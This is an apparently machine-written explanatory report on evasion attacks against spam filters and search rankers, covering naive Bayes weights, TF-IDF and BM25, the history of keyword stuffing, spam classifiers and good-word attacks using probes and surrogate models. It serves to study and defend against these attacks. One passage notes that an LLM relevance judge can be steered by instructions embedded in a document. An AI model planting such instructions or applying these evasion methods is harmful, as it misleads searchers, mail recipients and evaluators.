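# Keyword stuffing and other evasion attacks on text classifiers and ranking systems

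## How classifiers and rankers turn words into scores

A text classifier sorts text into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. A search ranker orders documents by how well they match a query, the words a user searches for. Both usually compute a numerical score from the text, and people who write the text can often find out what changes that score. Keyword stuffing is one of the oldest ways to use this knowledge. A web page's author repeats or adds words so that the page ranks higher in searches for them. Similarly, in a good-word attack, spammers add words typical of legitimate email so that a filter lets their messages through.

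Both are evasion attacks, which make a trained model misjudge an input by changing it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the earliest known instances to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that small changes to a message could defeat the simple classifiers then common in spam filters.

Misjudgements are fairly easy to identify in email because the recipient can say whether a message was spam, but people disagree about what counts as spam on the web. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, define spamming as any deliberate action that gives a page a better ranking than its true value justifies. Some search engine optimisers, who raise pages' rankings for a living, use the word only for pages that rank in searches unrelated to their topic. A camera shop that writes "camera" forty times on its front page is spamming under the first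 definition but not the second.

### Linear classifiers

The simplest text classifier holds one number for each word, its feature weight. To judge a message, the classifier adds up the weights of the words in it and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that word's weight. If the score exceeds the threshold, the classifier labels the message as spam.

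A University of Idaho lecture (2023), *AML in Spam Filtering, URL Detection, Cyber Physical Systems*, gives an example that it credits to Daniel Lowd. A spam message reads "Cheap mortgage now!!!" The word "cheap" has a weight of +1.0 and "mortgage" a weight of +1.5, so the message scores 2.5. This exceeds the threshold of 1.0, so the filter blocks the message. If the spammer adds two words that mostly occur in legitimate mail, each with a weight of −1.0, the score falls to 0.5 and the message gets through with the mortgage offer still readable.

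The filter's owner could lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch this message again, but the filter would then also block every legitimate message that scores between 0.4 and 1.0. Lowering the threshold always blocks more legitimate messages along with more spam, so the owner cannot keep doing it in response to attacks.

The weights themselves come from training data. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind of spam filter at the time when Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied the subject, they come from little more than counting. The filter's designer assumes that, within each class of mail, every word occurs independently of every other. (This is the "naive" part. In real English "San" makes "Francisco" far more likely.) The probability of a whole message X together with a class C is then a product:

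P(X, C) = P(C) · P(X₁|C) · P(X₂|C) · … · P(Xₙ|C)

P(C) is the share of all mail that belongs to the class, and P(Xᵢ|C) is the probability of feature i in mail of that class. Dividing the product for spam by the product for legitimate mail gives the odds that the message is spam, and taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over all features of log [P(Xᵢ|spam) / P(Xᵢ|legitimate)]

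The first term is the same for every message, so it can move over to the threshold. What remains is a sum of weights, one for each word:

weight of a word = log [P(word|spam) / P(word|legitimate)]

If "refinance" occurs in 5% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, the ratio is 10 and the weight, its natural logarithm, is about +2.3. If "agenda" occurs in 0.2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, the ratio is 0.1 and the weight is about −2.3, so the two words cancel out in a message that contains both. The absence of a word is also evidence, but it changes the score very little when most messages lack that word anyway.

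The independence assumption makes the filter quick to train, but it also helps the attacker. Each word has the same weight in every message, so a word that lowers the score of one spam message lowers the score of the next by the same amount, and a spammer can reuse a good list of such words. This is true of other linear filters too. Lowd and Meek also studied the maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, which is trained to label messages correctly rather than to describe how each class of mail looks. They note that its weights are different but its form is the same, a set of weights and a threshold. They expect a filter to be easier to evade if some of its words have very negative weights, because each of those words disguises more spam.

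### TF-IDF and BM25

Early search rankers were also sums over words, with the difference that only the words of the search query count. The classic weighting scheme is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. In the version in the textbook section *Tf-idf weighting* (2008), the score of document d for search query q is:

score(q, d) = the sum over each word t in q of TF(t, d) · IDF(t)

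TF(t, d) is the number of times that word t occurs in document d. IDF(t) depends on the collection as a whole:

IDF(t) = log (N / df(t))

N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number that contain t. Words that appear in fewer documents therefore count for more. In a collection of Reuters news stories cited in the companion section *Inverse document frequency*, "try" and "insurance" each occur about 10,400 times, but "try" appears in 8,760 documents and "insurance" in only 3,997. A page that contains "insurance" therefore gets a larger boost in a search for that word than a page that contains "try" gets in a search for "try".

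A page's author controls TF but has little influence on IDF, which depends on everybody else's pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina work through a slightly different version of the score, in which TF is the word's share of the text and IDF has no logarithm. A page of 30 words contains "apple" 6 times, so TF is 0.2. Four of the 40 documents in the collection contain the word, so IDF is 10, and the page scores 2 in a search for "apple". If the author adds ten more copies of "apple", the page has 16 in 40 words, so TF rises to 0.4 and the score doubles to 4. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call repetition the primary way to raise a TF-IDF score.

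When TF is a plain count, the lever has no end: fifty occurrences are worth fifty times as much as one. BM25, a later formula that many search systems adopted, removes this property. The form below combines the pieces set out in the textbook section *Okapi BM25*, which takes its name from Okapi, the first system to use the formula:

score(q, d) = the sum over each word t in q of IDF(t) · (k₁ + 1) · TF(t, d) / (k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/A) + TF(t, d))

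TF and IDF are as before, with TF a plain count. L is the length of the document, and A is the average document length in the collection. The operator of the search system chooses k₁, which controls how quickly repeated occurrences lose their value, and b, between 0 and 1, which controls how much length matters. Without tuning on test data, reasonable values are between 1.2 and 2 for k₁ and 0.75 for b.

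When k₁ = 1.2 and a document is of average length, L/A is 1, b drops out, and repetition affects the score through the factor 2.2 · TF / (1.2 + TF), which multiplies IDF.

| Occurrences of the word | Factor in TF-IDF (plain count) | Factor in BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.15 |

The BM25 factor stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. Search researchers call this limit saturation. It reflects the idea that a word's occurrences are evidence of what the document is about. A few are enough to establish the subject, and the fiftieth adds almost no further evidence.

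Saturation limits keyword stuffing but does not prevent it. Using a word five times instead of once still raises its contribution to the score by 77%. Saturation also applies to each word separately, so under BM25 a stuffer gains more by repeating every word of a likely search query a few times than by repeating one word many times. In a search for two equally rare words, for example, a page that contains each word five times scores 3.55 times the IDF, while a page that contains only one of them, fifty times, scores 2.15 times the IDF.

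The second restraint is the length penalty. Long documents contain more of every word, some because they are wordy and others because they cover more material, so b sets a compromise between full correction for length (b = 1) and none (b = 0). With b at 0.75, a single occurrence of the search word gets a factor of 0.71 in a document of twice the average length, compared with 1.0 in a document of average length.

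The length penalty does very little against plain repetition, even though every added word makes the page longer. Suppose the average page has 500 words, and an author adds 49 copies of a word to a 500-word page that already contains it once. The page grows to 549 words, and the factor for that word is 2.14, compared with 2.15 without the length penalty. The penalty lowers scores much more when an author pastes in thousands of different words to try to match many searches. On a 10,000-word page in the same collection, a word that occurs once gets a factor of only 0.11.

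### Crossing a threshold and passing competitors

BM25 is much like the spam filter. One can think of it as a linear classifier that takes a search query and a document and scores the evidence that the document is relevant to the query. With a threshold, it would label each pair as relevant or irrelevant, but a ranker does not need one because it only has to sort the documents by score.

This changes the attacker's goal. A spam message that scores 0.5 against a threshold of 1.0 gets through no matter what other spammers have sent, but a web page has to outscore other pages. Say that a user searches for a single word, all pages are of average length, and a rival page contains the word three times, for a factor of 1.57. A page with two occurrences (1.38) ranks below it. Two more copies raise that page to 1.69 and put it on top. If the rival then adds two copies as well, it reaches 1.77 and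 regains the lead, even though the first page's score has not dropped. Conversely, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that a poor page can reach the top results for an obscure word because hardly any other page contains it.

The difference is visible in how researchers write the two problems down. For classifiers, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) has the attacker minimise g(x), the score by which the classifier identifies malicious inputs, while the changed input x stays within a maximum distance of the original. For rankers, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Information Retrieval*, have the attacker look for the change p to a document d that maximises:

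K − π(q, d ⊕ p) + λ · Sim(d, d ⊕ p)

K is the length of the result list, d ⊕ p is the changed document, and π is that document's position in the list for search query q. The first part of the formula therefore grows as the document moves up the list. Sim measures how similar the changed document is to the original, and λ sets how much that similarity matters. The formula uses the document's position but not its score.

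Page authors also can't be sure which words will count, because that depends on what the user types into the search. Spammers don't face this uncertainty, since a spam filter applies the same weights to every message. Liu and colleagues therefore separate attacks on a single search query from attacks on a group of queries about the same topic, such as the various ways people ask about treating diabetes. Attacking a group of queries is harder, and closer to what a website owner wants.

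### Retrievers, rerankers and LLM judges

Modern search systems usually use more than one ranker. A retriever first picks a set of candidate documents from the whole collection. It has to be fast because the collection may hold many millions of documents. The retriever can be BM25 or a neural retriever, which converts each document into a list of numbers in advance, converts the query in the same way when it arrives, and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

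A reranker then improves the order of the candidates. A neural reranker typically processes the query and one document together, which takes far more computation but lets the model account for how the words in the two texts relate. An attacker may need to get past both stages. Liu and colleagues distinguish retrieval attacks, which aim to bring a document into the candidate set, from ranking attacks, which aim to move an existing candidate up.

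An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade how relevant a document is to a search query. Search companies and researchers can use the grades to order results, or to evaluate a search system without paying people to read its output. When the grades are fixed levels, the attacker again has to get a document across a threshold, here the one between two grades. Unlike the other rankers, an LLM judge receives its instructions and the document as one stretch of text, so a document can include its own instructions to the model.

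In a neural ranker, a word's effect on the score depends on the words around it rather than on a fixed weight, so an attacker cannot reuse one list of good words everywhere. Neural rankers were still the easiest to manipulate in a comparison of eight rankers reported by Liu and colleagues. Judged by changes in the top result and in the ranked list, four neural rankers were the most vulnerable and BM25 was the least. The comparison used only 1,279 documents and 31 search queries, so the exact order is less reliable than the gap between the most and least vulnerable rankers.

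### What the attacker changes and what the attacker can see

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, while a poisoning attack changes the model by tampering with its training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 how poisoning works against SpamBayes, a spam filter that its users retrain on the mail they receive. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary dictionary words. These messages enter the training data labeled as spam, so retraining raises the spam scores of those words, and the filter starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. The messages may look just like those in a good-word attack, but a good-word attack gets one message past the current filter, while this attack makes the retrained filter block other people's mail.

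The common term "corpus poisoning" blurs this distinction. Search researchers use it when an attacker plants documents in the collection that a system searches. If the ranker does not train on those documents, its parameters stay the same, and the attack is evasion by NIST's definitions.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters, which for a linear filter are its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker does not. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's type but not its weights. Much early research assumed that attackers had complete knowledge of the target, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. NIST defends white-box tests as a way to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

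A black-box attacker can still learn a lot by submitting test inputs and observing the outputs. Security researchers often call these inputs queries, but this report calls them probes to avoid confusion with search queries. Some systems return a score for each probe, so the attacker can measure how much each change helps. Others return only a label, which is still informative near the threshold. If adding one word to a message that is just barely spam gets it through, that word must have a negative weight. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 probes, according to NIST. Access is often easy to get. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that an attacker can open an email account with the provider whose filter is the target. In web search, anyone can enter a query and see how the results are ranked.

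Attackers can also use the answers to train a surrogate model that imitates the hidden target. They work out their changes on the surrogate, where they have white-box access, and then try them on the real system. NIST mentions researchers who used this method to get past ProofPoint's commercial email protection system. *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that even an attacker who knows the target's learning algorithm may want a surrogate, because the target can be too complex to optimise against. Without any feedback from the target, the attacker has to train the surrogate on ordinary labelled examples. The surrogate then learns to recognise spam, and it resembles the target only to the extent that the target is accurate.

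For a ranker, the feedback is the list of results. In a method that Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker submits many search queries, marks the top k documents in each list as relevant, and marks the rest as irrelevant. For each query, the surrogate trains on this loss:

max(0, η − s(top) + s(rest))

Here s(top) and s(rest) are the surrogate's scores for documents from the two groups. The loss is zero once the first score exceeds the second by a margin η, so training pushes the surrogate towards the target's ordering, regardless of the target's actual scores. In tests on MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries and documents, attacking through a surrogate instead of with access to the model's parameters (white-box access) lowered the success rate from 94.4% to 91.4% against a neural reranker and from 71.1% to 69.9% against a neural retriever.

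## Keyword stuffing in web search, 1996 to 2011

On 22 May 1996 the Boston Herald published "Porn sneaks way back on Web", in which Eric Convey described site operators who loaded their pages with hundreds of extraneous terms so that search engines would list them among legitimate sites. According to Wikipedia's *Spamdexing*, the article contains the earliest known use of the name for this practice, "spamdexing", a blend of "spamming" and "indexing". The practice was slightly older. *Spamdex* (1997), an entry in the computing dictionary FOLDOC, quotes the journalist Andrew Leonard, who recalled that in the summer of 1995 an author only had to add the word "sex" a thousand times to the end of a page to attract engines such as Lycos, though he added that the engines' operators caught on fast.

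### Why added words worked

Early search engines took their ranking methods from information retrieval, a field that had mostly tested them on small, well-controlled collections such as scientific papers and news stories. The people who wrote those documents had nothing to gain from a high rank, but Brin and Page pointed out in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, that web authors did. Anyone could publish anything on the web, search engines directed a great deal of traffic, and the share of web servers on .com domains had grown from 1.5% in 1993 to over 60% in 1997. Google (2009) later recalled that the engines also ranked a page only by its own content, all of which its author controlled.

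Pringle, Allison and Dowe (1998) tried to infer from search results what Lycos, Infoseek, AltaVista and Excite rewarded. They picked 50 one-word searches at random from 60,000 that people had typed into another engine, Magellan, ran them on the four engines, and saved up to 200 results for each search. For comparison, they used an equal number of pages that the same engine had returned for other words. For each engine, a program then built a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that predicts whether the engine will return a page.

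In all four trees the most important attribute was how often the page contained the search word. This partly reflects how the comparison pages were chosen, since a page returned by a search for "poultry" seldom mentions modems. The tests lower in the trees are more informative. Among pages longer than about 14 kilobytes that contained the word, Lycos had returned 97% of the sampled pages with fewer than 171 occurrences, but only 46% of those with more. For AltaVista the figures were 95% below 120 occurrences and 30% above. Pringle and colleagues inferred that the engines already penalised extreme repetition. Competition between pages may explain part of the drop, because each engine returned only about 200 pages per search and the words repeated most probably appear on the most competing pages.

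Pringle and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They invented a word, chose seven places on a page where it could appear, such as the title, and made 128 pages to cover every combination. Three months later, Infoseek was the only engine that had indexed a significant number of the pages, and it had indexed only 32. Infoseek displayed a score beside each result, so they could fit a linear formula to the scores, in which the title had the largest weight. In later terms, the pages were probes and the formula was a surrogate model of a black-box ranker.

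### Techniques for stuffing a page

In 2005, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina organised web spam techniques into a taxonomy, with help from experts at a major search company. Page authors control how often a term appears on their page (term frequency, or TF) but not how rare it is across all pages (inverse document frequency, or IDF), so they can aim for a high score in one particular search or for some score in many.

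Repetition means using one word or a few many times so that the page ranks higher in searches for those words. Dumping means pasting in a large number of unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary, so that the page matches many different searches.

Dumping works best for searches that include rare words. Authors can't change a word's IDF, but they can include words whose IDF is already high. In a collection of a million pages, a word that occurs on 10 of them has an IDF of 11.5 (using natural logarithms), and a word that occurs on 100,000 has an IDF of 2.3. If the score uses plain word counts, one copy of the rare word adds as much as five copies of the common one, and few other pages contain it. An author who pastes in a dictionary doesn't need to know which rare words people will search for.

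In weaving, the spammer copies someone else's text, such as a news article, and inserts spam words at random positions, producing sentences such as "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing". This works when the original article is about a topic so obscure that few other pages cover it. It also hides repetition from filters that look for the same word many times in a row. In phrase stitching, the spammer joins sentences from several sources, so the page can appear in searches on any of their topics.

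Spammers can stuff keywords into several parts of a page, which search engineers call fields. The body is the simplest and most popular place. The title is more effective because engines usually give its words more weight. Some engines also split a page's address into words, so spammers put strings of keywords there, such as "buy-canon-rebel-20d-lens-case". Meta tags are notes in a page's header that browsers don't display, and one of them exists to hold keywords. Engines credit the words in anchor text, the clickable text of a link, to the page the link points to as well as the page it is on. Spammers therefore stuff anchor text on other pages to raise the ranking of the page they want to promote.

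A page that repeats "cheap cameras" two hundred times puts visitors off, so spammers hide the repeated words. They usually make the text the same colour as the background. They can also use a script to make the words invisible, or redirect visitors to another page before they see anything. In cloaking, the spammer's server detects a search engine's crawler, the program that downloads pages for the engine, and sends it a stuffed page while human visitors get a clean one.

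Estimates of the amount of web spam varied. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina collected three samples from 2002 and 2003, in which 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites were spam. They estimated that spam made up 10 to 15% of the web's content overall.

### How search engines replied

Search engines first responded by distrusting text that readers could not see. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that metadata had largely failed in web search because authors abused any text that users did not see directly. Infoseek warned that it ignored meta fields that used a word more than six times. Google went further and ignored the keywords meta tag altogether, which meant that honest authors' keywords had no effect either. Google gave the example of a business that puts a competitor's name in its keywords tag, which does not affect the ranking.

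Search engines also limited how much repeating a word could raise a page's ranking. The original Google counted a word's occurrences separately in titles, link text, large print, small print and so on, and gave each type its own weight. The score for each type rose with the count at first and then levelled off, much as it does in BM25.

Brin and Page's larger change was to bring in evidence from other people's pages. PageRank, their measure of a page's importance, depends on the pages T₁ to Tₙ that link to page A:

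PR(A) = (1 − d) + d · (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link therefore counts for more when it comes from an important page that has few other links. Google combined PageRank with the text score, so a stuffed page that nobody linked to was at a disadvantage.

Spammers responded with link spam. They built "farms" of pages that all linked to one target, posted links in blog comments, and bought expired domains that still had incoming links. Domains and hosting had become cheap enough by 2005 that farms were common. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report spam even near the top of the PageRank scale in the 2003 sample of sites. The second-highest of the 20 PageRank bands contained only 665 sites, and almost 20% of those sampled from it were spam, though at most 50 sites were sampled from each band.

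Spammers combined keyword stuffing with link spam, since importance alone does not make a page match a search. Search engines therefore still needed a way to recognise stuffed text.

### Classifiers for stuffed pages

Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, trained a classifier to detect spam pages from their content. They inspected by hand a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a crawl of 105 million that MSN Search made in August 2004, and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. MSN's crawler already discarded some spam, so they regard their figures as conservative.

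"Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis" (2006) describes features for identifying spam, most of which follow from how people make stuffed pages. Repetition, for instance, makes a page easy to compress, because a program such as gzip can replace the second copy of a passage with a short reference to the first. In the paper's sample, the average page shrank to a little under half its size, and 70% of the pages that shrank to a quarter or less were spam.

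Dumping makes pages long, and spam was more common among longer pages. But spam was still the minority at almost every length, so a filter based on word count alone would wrongly flag many legitimate pages. Title length was a better indicator. Most pages with titles of 24 words or more were spam, although only 1.2% of all pages had titles that long.

Stuffed keywords also lack the common words of ordinary prose, such as "the" and "of". Ntoulas and colleagues measured what share of a page's words came from the 200 most frequent words in the collection. The share averaged 36%, and spam became more common as it fell. A spammer could defeat this measure by repeating "the", so a second feature counted how many of the 500 most frequent words appeared on the page at least once. The few pages that contained three quarters or more of those words were far more likely than others to be spam.

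Even random words in natural proportions do not form natural sequences. To detect this, the researchers split each page into overlapping runs of n words, called n-grams, and looked up how common each run was across the collection. For a page with k such runs:

independent likelihood = −(1/k) · the sum over all runs of log P(run)

P(run) is the number of times the run occurs in the collection divided by the total number of runs. A high value of the feature means that the page consists of rare runs. Spam was more common at both extremes, probably because random text produces rare runs and repetitive text produces very common ones. A related feature used the probability of each run's last word given the words before it.

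Other features detect signs that a page was not meant for human readers. Spam pages often had less formatting code relative to their text. Some had unusually long words, because spammers ran words together ("freemp3") to catch searchers who left out the space. Half of the pages with an average word length of eight letters were spam, as was every sampled page with an average of ten. The share of text inside links was a weaker sign of spam.

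No single feature was enough, so Ntoulas and colleagues fed all of them into a decision tree. They then tried two ways of combining ten trees. In bagging, each tree is trained on a different random resample of the training pages, and the majority vote determines the classification. In boosting, the trees are trained one after another, with extra weight on the pages that earlier trees got wrong, and their votes count unequally. To test each version, they split the sample into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set.

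| Method | Spam caught (of 2,364) | Legitimate pages flagged (of 14,804) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | 660 | 364 | 2,068 |
| One tree, all features | 1,940 | 364 | 788 |
| Bagging | 1,995 | 193 | 562 |
| Boosting | 2,037 | 199 | 526 |

Labeling every page legitimate would produce 2,364 errors. Using compression, the best single feature, reduced that number by only one eighth. With boosting, a classifier that used all the features caught 86.2% of the spam and misclassified 3.1% of all pages.

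These results are for spam made by people who had never encountered the classifier. Ntoulas and colleagues expected its accuracy to fall as spammers adapted. They noted that adding frequent words to a meaningless page would fool one of the features, but thought it would be relatively hard to fool all of them at once. They also argued that a search engine doesn't need perfect detection, as long as it catches enough spam to make spamming less profitable than writing something useful.

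### The effect of spam on the TREC 2009 rankings

In *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2011) measured how much spam filtering improves search results, which a count of captured spam pages doesn't show. They used the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups ran the same 50 searches on ClueWeb09 and human assessors judged the results. ClueWeb09 is a crawl of about a billion pages, of which the groups searched at most the English half.

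The results were worse than Cormack and colleagues had expected, and spam seemed a likely cause. One of their groups had tried 67 searches on the collection before the conference. The group later checked 756 top-ten results and found that 612 (81%) were spam or junk.

Their filter was much simpler than the one Ntoulas and colleagues had built. It treated each page as a string of characters and recorded which four-character sequences occurred in it. "Cheap cameras" contains "chea", "heap", "eap " and so on. A page's score was the sum of the weights of its sequences, as in the linear spam filters that the same researchers had used on email. Training went through the example pages once and adjusted the weights after each:

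new weights = old weights + 0.002 · X · (y − 1/(1 + e^(−score)))

X marks the sequences that occur on the page, and y is 1 for spam and 0 for other pages. The fraction converts the score into a probability of spam. If the filter gives a spam page a probability of 0.2, the weight of every sequence on that page rises by 0.002 × 0.8, or 0.0016. The filter scored all 503.9 million English pages in about 48 hours on one ordinary PC.

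Cormack and colleagues trained it on three sets of examples. One came from a 2006 crawl of British websites that other researchers had labelled. Another was the 756 results they had checked by hand. For the third, they reasoned that spammers would take keywords from lists of popular searches. They ran the 1,000 most popular searches of 2008, beginning with "britney spears", and labelled the top ten results of each as spam without looking at them. Their legitimate examples were pages listed in the Open Directory, a web directory.

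| Training examples | Spam pages | Legitimate pages | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British websites, 2006 | 767 | 7,474 | 0.94 |
| Results of popular searches | about 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.88 |
| Results checked by hand | 612 | 144 | 0.92 |
| All three filters combined | – | – | 0.95 |

AUC is the probability that the filter gives a random spam page a higher score than a random legitimate one, so guessing would give 0.5. Here it was measured on 461 other search results that a second group had labelled. The popular searches worked surprisingly well for a set that required no human judgement, which suggests that spammers were stuffing their pages with whatever people searched for most.

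The researchers then took the rankings submitted by TREC participants, deleted the pages that the combined filter considered most spammy, and moved the remaining pages up. They measured precision at 10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant. They had to estimate it because some of the pages that moved up had never been judged for relevance.

| Collection | Sets of rankings | Share of pages removed as spam | Average precision at 10, before → after | Sets that improved |
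|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pages (about 500 million) | 37 | 70% | 0.25 → 0.42 | 36 |
| Smaller subset (about 50 million) | 34 | 50% | 0.37 → 0.46 | 33 |

Deleting pages at random made almost no difference. The one set in the larger collection that did not improve consisted entirely of Wikipedia pages.

The gains were largest for the simplest rankers. One submission, which scored pages almost entirely by word counts, had the lowest precision before filtering (0.08). Filtering raised it to 0.44, higher than any unfiltered submission. In the larger collection, submissions' precision before filtering was almost uncorrelated with their precision afterwards (0.09). Differences between ranking methods mattered less than how much spam each method let through.

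Filtering also helped some groups that had already dealt with spam. One group had raised its precision from 0.14 to 0.40 using Yahoo's spam labels. Cormack and colleagues raised it further, to 0.47, by moving spammy pages down the ranking instead of deleting them, with thresholds learned from the other searches. At TREC 2010, none of the several groups that tried to beat the filter's spam scores with link-based methods succeeded.

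It is less clear how much of the improvement came from removing keyword stuffing. The labels also covered link farms, malicious pages and plain junk, and the filter may have learned to recognise low quality in general. Cormack and colleagues thought this unlikely and, if true, harmless. It would be harmless to searchers, but it means the rise from 0.25 to 0.42 measures the combined damage from spam and junk. Most of the rankings also came from research systems with little protection against spam, so a commercial engine would probably have gained less.

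### Satisfying the ranker and the classifier

In January 2011 the Google engineer Matt Cutts announced a redesigned "document-level classifier" that made it harder for pages with spammy content to rank highly. According to AFP's *Google targets spam-laden websites* (2011), Cutts said that spam in Google's results had fallen by more than half in five years but had recently risen slightly. The redesigned classifier looked for repeated words and phrases typical of automated, self-promoting blog comments.

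A stuffed page now needed a high score from the ranker and a low one from the spam classifier. Heavy repetition is a bad way to get both, because extra copies of a term add little to a BM25 score and make the page much easier to compress, which a classifier can use as a sign of spam.

Disguising the page can also lower its ranking. The filter that Cormack and colleagues built does not count how often a sequence occurs, so repeating "camera" barely changes the page's spam score. To evade the filter, an author has to remove sequences typical of spam or add text typical of good pages. Suppose a page of average length, 500 words, contains "camera" five times, and its author adds 500 words of innocent text to lower the spam score. BM25's length penalty then reduces the factor for "camera" from 1.77 to 1.55, and the page may rank below its competitors. An email spammer has no competitors to outrank,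 so padding a message with innocent words does not have this drawback.

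## Good-word attacks on spam filters, 2004 to 2009

Before padding a message, a spammer has to know which words the filter treats as innocent. Paul Graham, an early champion of Bayesian spam filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find out, because the words that count most in a message's favour are the names of the recipient's friends and the vocabulary of the recipient's work, which differ from one inbox to the next. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, compared this argument with the tests that he and others had run since.

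### The first tests

In 2004 Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, a Bayesian filter that users train on their own mail. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. To learn which words worked, he then sent one user 10,000 versions of the message, each with different random words and a web bug. A web bug is an image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the email, which shows the sender that the message got through. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that got through and found a small set of words that would get the spam past POPFile.

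As Graham had predicted, the words were personal. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had once gone to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The contributor also described an easier trick that a few spammers already used, which was to reply to something the victim had posted on a public mailing list and quote it in full, so that the spam contained the victim's own vocabulary. Even this takes far more work than sending one message to millions of addresses. An email program that does not load remote images defeats the web bug.

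Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether a spammer could use words common in everybody's mail instead of personal words. They added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam message, an advertisement for a program that removes spyware. Some versions used random dictionary words, and others used words from a list of common English words that they had cleared of spammy ones. They made 1,000 versions of each kind at each length and ran them through two filters trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. One of the filters, SpamBayes, has a middle category, "unsure".

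| Words added | Dictionary words: passed as legitimate | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: passed as legitimate | Common words: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

Attacks using common words needed about a quarter as much padding as those using dictionary words. Adding the original advertisement to SpamBayes's training data helped only a little, since 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed. The other filter, CRM114, blocked every message in the experiment. Its spam scores rose with the number of common words, perhaps because the random mixtures contained word sequences that it associated with spam.

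Graham-Cumming notes a criticism of these results. The test messages had hardly any header information, such as the route a message took to the recipient, and most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. Wittel and Wu also padded only one message, so their figures are weak evidence about spam in general.

### Guessing good words without probes

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on a much larger scale in 2005. Their data came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of their mail as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. The filters used almost 290,000 features, mostly words in the subject line or body, plus properties of the header.

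They set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed this high rate partly to users who mislabel messages or disagree about what spam is. The filters were even easier to attack at a 5% rate. When both filters blocked the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

To compare the filters' weaknesses, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding any set of words whose weights sum to −1, such as 100 words with a weight of −0.01 each, gets half of the blocked spam through.

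An attacker without access to the filter has to guess which words to add. The crudest approach, adding random dictionary words, made messages look more like spam to both filters, because the average dictionary word had a positive weight. By then most email was spam, and much of it already contained random words from earlier attempts at the same attack. Legitimate mail uses a narrower vocabulary, so an unusual word picked at random was more likely to have appeared in spam.

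Common English words did better, but the attacker usually needed more than 1,000 of them. These words are also common in spam, so the filter gives each one a weight close to zero.

Lowd and Meek made their best guesses at good words by ranking words by how much more often they occurred in legitimate text than in spam. Spam was available from a public archive, but legitimate email is private and hard to collect, so they used public text in its place: Reuters news stories from 1987, written and spoken British English, and Usenet discussions from 1992. The ranking is close to how naive Bayes calculates its weights, so the attacker in effect trains a surrogate filter on whatever text is available. With the best choice of text, 112 words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 were enough for the maximum entropy filter.

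The best source of text depended on the filter, so an attacker would need some luck to choose the right one. News stories worked best against naive Bayes but worst against maximum entropy, where the number of words needed rose to 735. The reverse was true of Usenet text. Lowd and Meek calculated these numbers from typical word weights and did not test them by padding real messages.

### Finding good words with probes

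An attacker with an account behind the filter can do much better by sending test emails, although the only feedback is whether the filter blocks each one. The attacker learns little from a result unless the message scores near the threshold, so they first need a message that the filter only just classifies as spam.

Lowd and Meek look for two messages that differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the filter's threshold. To find them, the attacker turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time. The attacker starts with a message that gets through, removes the words that the spam message does not contain, and then adds the spam message's words, sending a probe after every change. The attacker stops when the label flips from legitimate to spam and keeps the last two versions.

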